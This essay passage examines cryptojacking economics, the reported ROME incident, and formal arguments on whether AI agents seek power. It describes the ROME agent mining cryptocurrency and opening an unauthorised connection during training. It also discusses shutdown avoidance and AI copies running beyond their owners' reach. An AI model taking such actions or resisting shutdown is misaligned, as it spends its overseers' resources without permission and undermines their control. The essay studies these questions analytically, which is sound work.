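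Detection is the main limit on criminals who mine on other people's computers. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) describes a tradeoff for attackers, in which using more of a website visitor's processor earns more but slows the computer and makes its fan noisy. Some malicious programs mine only while the computer is idle, or stop when the owner opens a task manager. Mining pools sometimes ban accounts that look like botnets. Criminals on underground forums advised one another to stay below about 2,000 machines, though others explained how to run bigger botnets by hiding the connections. The ten most successful campaigns made about 60% of the money, and the largest made some $20 million and was still running in April 2019.

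Thieves also waste far more than they gain. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) traced just over $8,100 in coins to a group called TeamTNT, whose victims had received cloud-computing bills of more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the group earned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* notes that the group may have had other wallets, which would lower the ratio. A miner paying its own bills would never spend $53 to earn a dollar, but TeamTNT's bills went to its victims.

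The ratio was lower for Charles Parks, who obtained over $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers in 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million in coins. Parks told one provider that the computing was for an online training company with 10,000 students. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, a judge sentenced Parks in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes. The providers were free to refuse him, but they had little reason to while they believed his story.

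The security company Trend Micro reports that gangs of thieves also compete for the same cloud machines, each trying to run its own mining software in place of the others'. In a market, such competition would raise the price and discourage some buyers. Here it brings the machines' owners nothing, and it has made some gangs more skilled.

Theft continues in newer forms. In November 2026, attackers diverted the output of more than 1,000 Bitcoin mines to their own accounts (InternetUA, *Понад 1000 біткоїн-ферм постраждали від масштабної хакерської атаки*, 2026). At its peak the attack captured 1.9 EH/s, about 0.2% of the network, and the longest episode lasted 49 minutes. At that month's hashprice, even 49 minutes at the peak rate would have earned less than $2,000. Fadilpašić's *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (2026) reports that attackers are also hijacking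 the gateways that connect companies to AI services.

### The ROME incident

In at least one reported case, an AI agent appears to have started mining cryptocurrency without permission. A research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was building the agent, ROME, to carry out software tasks by running code and using other tools. The team describes the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), and Axios brought it to a wide audience in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

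During training, an AI agent diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The researchers began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like mining, and some looked like attempts to reach parts of the internal network. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. They then matched the alert times to particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused the traffic.

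Nobody had asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them. The researchers concluded that they were "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards an agent for successful attempts at a task. They then collected examples of safe behaviour for later training and, according to Axios, tightened the restrictions on the model.

The match between alerts and logs is fairly good evidence that the agent's own commands caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence about why the agent ran them. If mining was a means to an end, the coins should have helped the agent with something, and it's hard to see how they would help with a programming task graded by automated tests. "Instrumental" might mean that the agent wanted resources, or only that mining was a by-product of letting it use tools freely.

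Other explanations fit the same observations. The agent may have imitated mining code from its training data. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* raises this possibility but notes that nobody knows what triggered the behaviour. ROME's developers trained it on about a million code repositories from GitHub, and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had found that GitHub was the most common host for the mining malware they could trace to a website. The agent could also have run infected code or followed hidden instructions, and in either case the logs would still show it starting the miner. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency that malicious add-ons for AI tools can trick users into running mining software.

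ROME may not even have been the model responsible. The paper attributes the episodes to reinforcement learning but reports them in a section on preparing training data, some of which other models generated. The most useful missing evidence is who would have received the coins. If the agent had created the receiving account and later tried to spend from it, that would support the claim about goals, while an account belonging to a known criminal campaign would suggest infected code.

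The incident shows that an agent can divert resources without instructions, but it should change little about anyone's estimate of whether AI agents seek resources. It more clearly illustrates how limits work when an agent doesn't pay for what it uses. A firewall caught the diversion, but a higher price for computing would not have stopped it, because the team, not the agent, paid for the processors.

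### Whether AI systems would seek power

The best-known formal argument that they would comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they model an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might care about:

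$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state *s*, *V*\* is the total reward from the best possible plan, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent already has and leaves only future rewards.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of *k* final states and stay there, its power is *k*/(*k* + 1). An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, so its power is ½. An agent with two final states has a power of ⅔, and one with ten has about 0.91.

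Turner and colleagues use this idea to show that most reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, if an agent can end in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, there are six ways to assign the states rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so the agent avoids it in the other four. They prove a general version of this result. They also conjecture that agents who care enough about the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

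Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that the case for worrying about catastrophe requires much more than this. Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that something would help an agent with the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the law also matter. The argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

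Thorstad objects that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown. An agent could keep its options open in order to save whales, and the mathematics doesn't imply that it would disempower anyone. Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are two others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 out of 12 cases. By the same counting argument, most agents would go there and stay, and designers could remove the danger by offering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat ten dull states as one, then counting states isn't much evidence about shutdown either.

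Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do by shuffling those values. This is convincing for an agent whose values we know, but less reassuring when we don't know them, which is the situation that worries people. Thorstad replies that today's language models understand human values well, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. A good answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what an agent does when it is running code for hours. The ROME episode, whatever caused it, involved actions its developers would never have approved, though it was nowhere near the kind of power-seeking that the catastrophic claim requires.

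Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He drops Turner and colleagues' assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time, and represents the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events in which each path ends in an outcome. The agent chooses whatever gives it the best expected result, and its goals are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. Tarsney calls a goal convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it, and finds that power is convergent under several definitions of power.

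The result often makes no prediction, however, because many options don't differ clearly in power. Suppose one choice leads to control of a power station and another to control of a chip factory, and each makes possible some outcomes that the other doesn't. Without knowing the agent's goals, nobody can say which gives it more power. But a choice that leads to control of both includes everything the other two offer, so an agent that chooses well can't do worse with it, whatever its goals (leaving aside what it takes to get that control). Tarsney therefore concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

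The dispute mostly leaves out how competition limits an agent's options. In a market with many rivals, an agent chooses among modest options, such as one contract or another, and instrumental convergence predicts little about its choice. The prediction becomes stronger when one agent could take control of nearly everything, but competition has already failed by then.

### What mining can test

Thorstad bases the discussion on a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that it will become possible to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. Building safe agents will be much harder than building unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people. Their pursuit of power will grow until humanity has lost all control, which will be a catastrophe.

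The mining record bears on two of these steps. It supports the claim about incentives, because miners abandoned Nakamoto's gentleman's agreement as soon as faster hardware offered an advantage, and no one company could have stopped the race by dropping out. The evidence is mixed on whether power-seeking would scale up, which depends partly on external limits. Lack of money often stopped miners from expanding, and local governments stopped some of them, but rising electricity prices rarely did. High electricity prices are therefore a doubtful safeguard against an agent with plenty of money.

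The mining record can't show whether AI systems would seek power or how hard it is to make them safe. It also can't separate the effects of the market from those of miners' own values. Most miners paid their bills, and some surely did so because they had scruples about stealing, which is the reason Thorstad gives for not robbing banks. An agent without such scruples might have stolen far more under the same market conditions.

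### How close the analogy is

Mining may be too easy a test of market limits because the network as a whole has no plans or foresight, can't deceive, and can't accept losses now to control supply later. In the model, competing buyers whose output is worth $100 per MWh end up with no profit, while a single buyer makes $4.5 billion a year. An agent that could drive out its rivals by losing $4 billion a year for three years would recover the money in less than three more years. This would be a poor plan in mining, because new miners could enter as soon as profits returned, but a better one for an agent that could also control the supply of chips or power.

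Individual miners plan and sometimes deceive, and their record suggests what a more capable AI system might try. Parks invented a company to get computing power. Some Chinese miners hid their location after the ban. American mining firms went to court and stopped a government survey of their electricity use. These actions took ordinary human skill, and each made it harder for someone else to refuse or object.

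Mining also depends on people in a way that a capable AI system might not. Miners earn income only because other people want to buy coins, and those people can stop at any time. Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, makes the related point that disempowering humans could close off options for an AI agent by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. An AI system that sells services to people and relies on them to build its chips has a reason to leave them prosperous, but that reason weakens as the system learns to do without them.

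In another respect, mining is harder to limit than an AI system that a company runs on its own servers. Nobody owns the Bitcoin network, so nobody can switch it off. China shut down about half of it in 2021, and miners elsewhere took over the rewards. The company can shut its AI system down, cut the system's budget or change what the system is rewarded for. Ethereum may be the better comparison, because its developers and users ended its mining by changing the network's rules.

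That comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the owner is willing to act. Ethereum's miners lost their income but could not block the change. An AI company would have to switch off its own source of income, and would first have to notice that something was wrong. Copies of a system running on other people's computers would be harder to stop. If those copies earned money for the people running them, shutting one down would leave more customers for the others.
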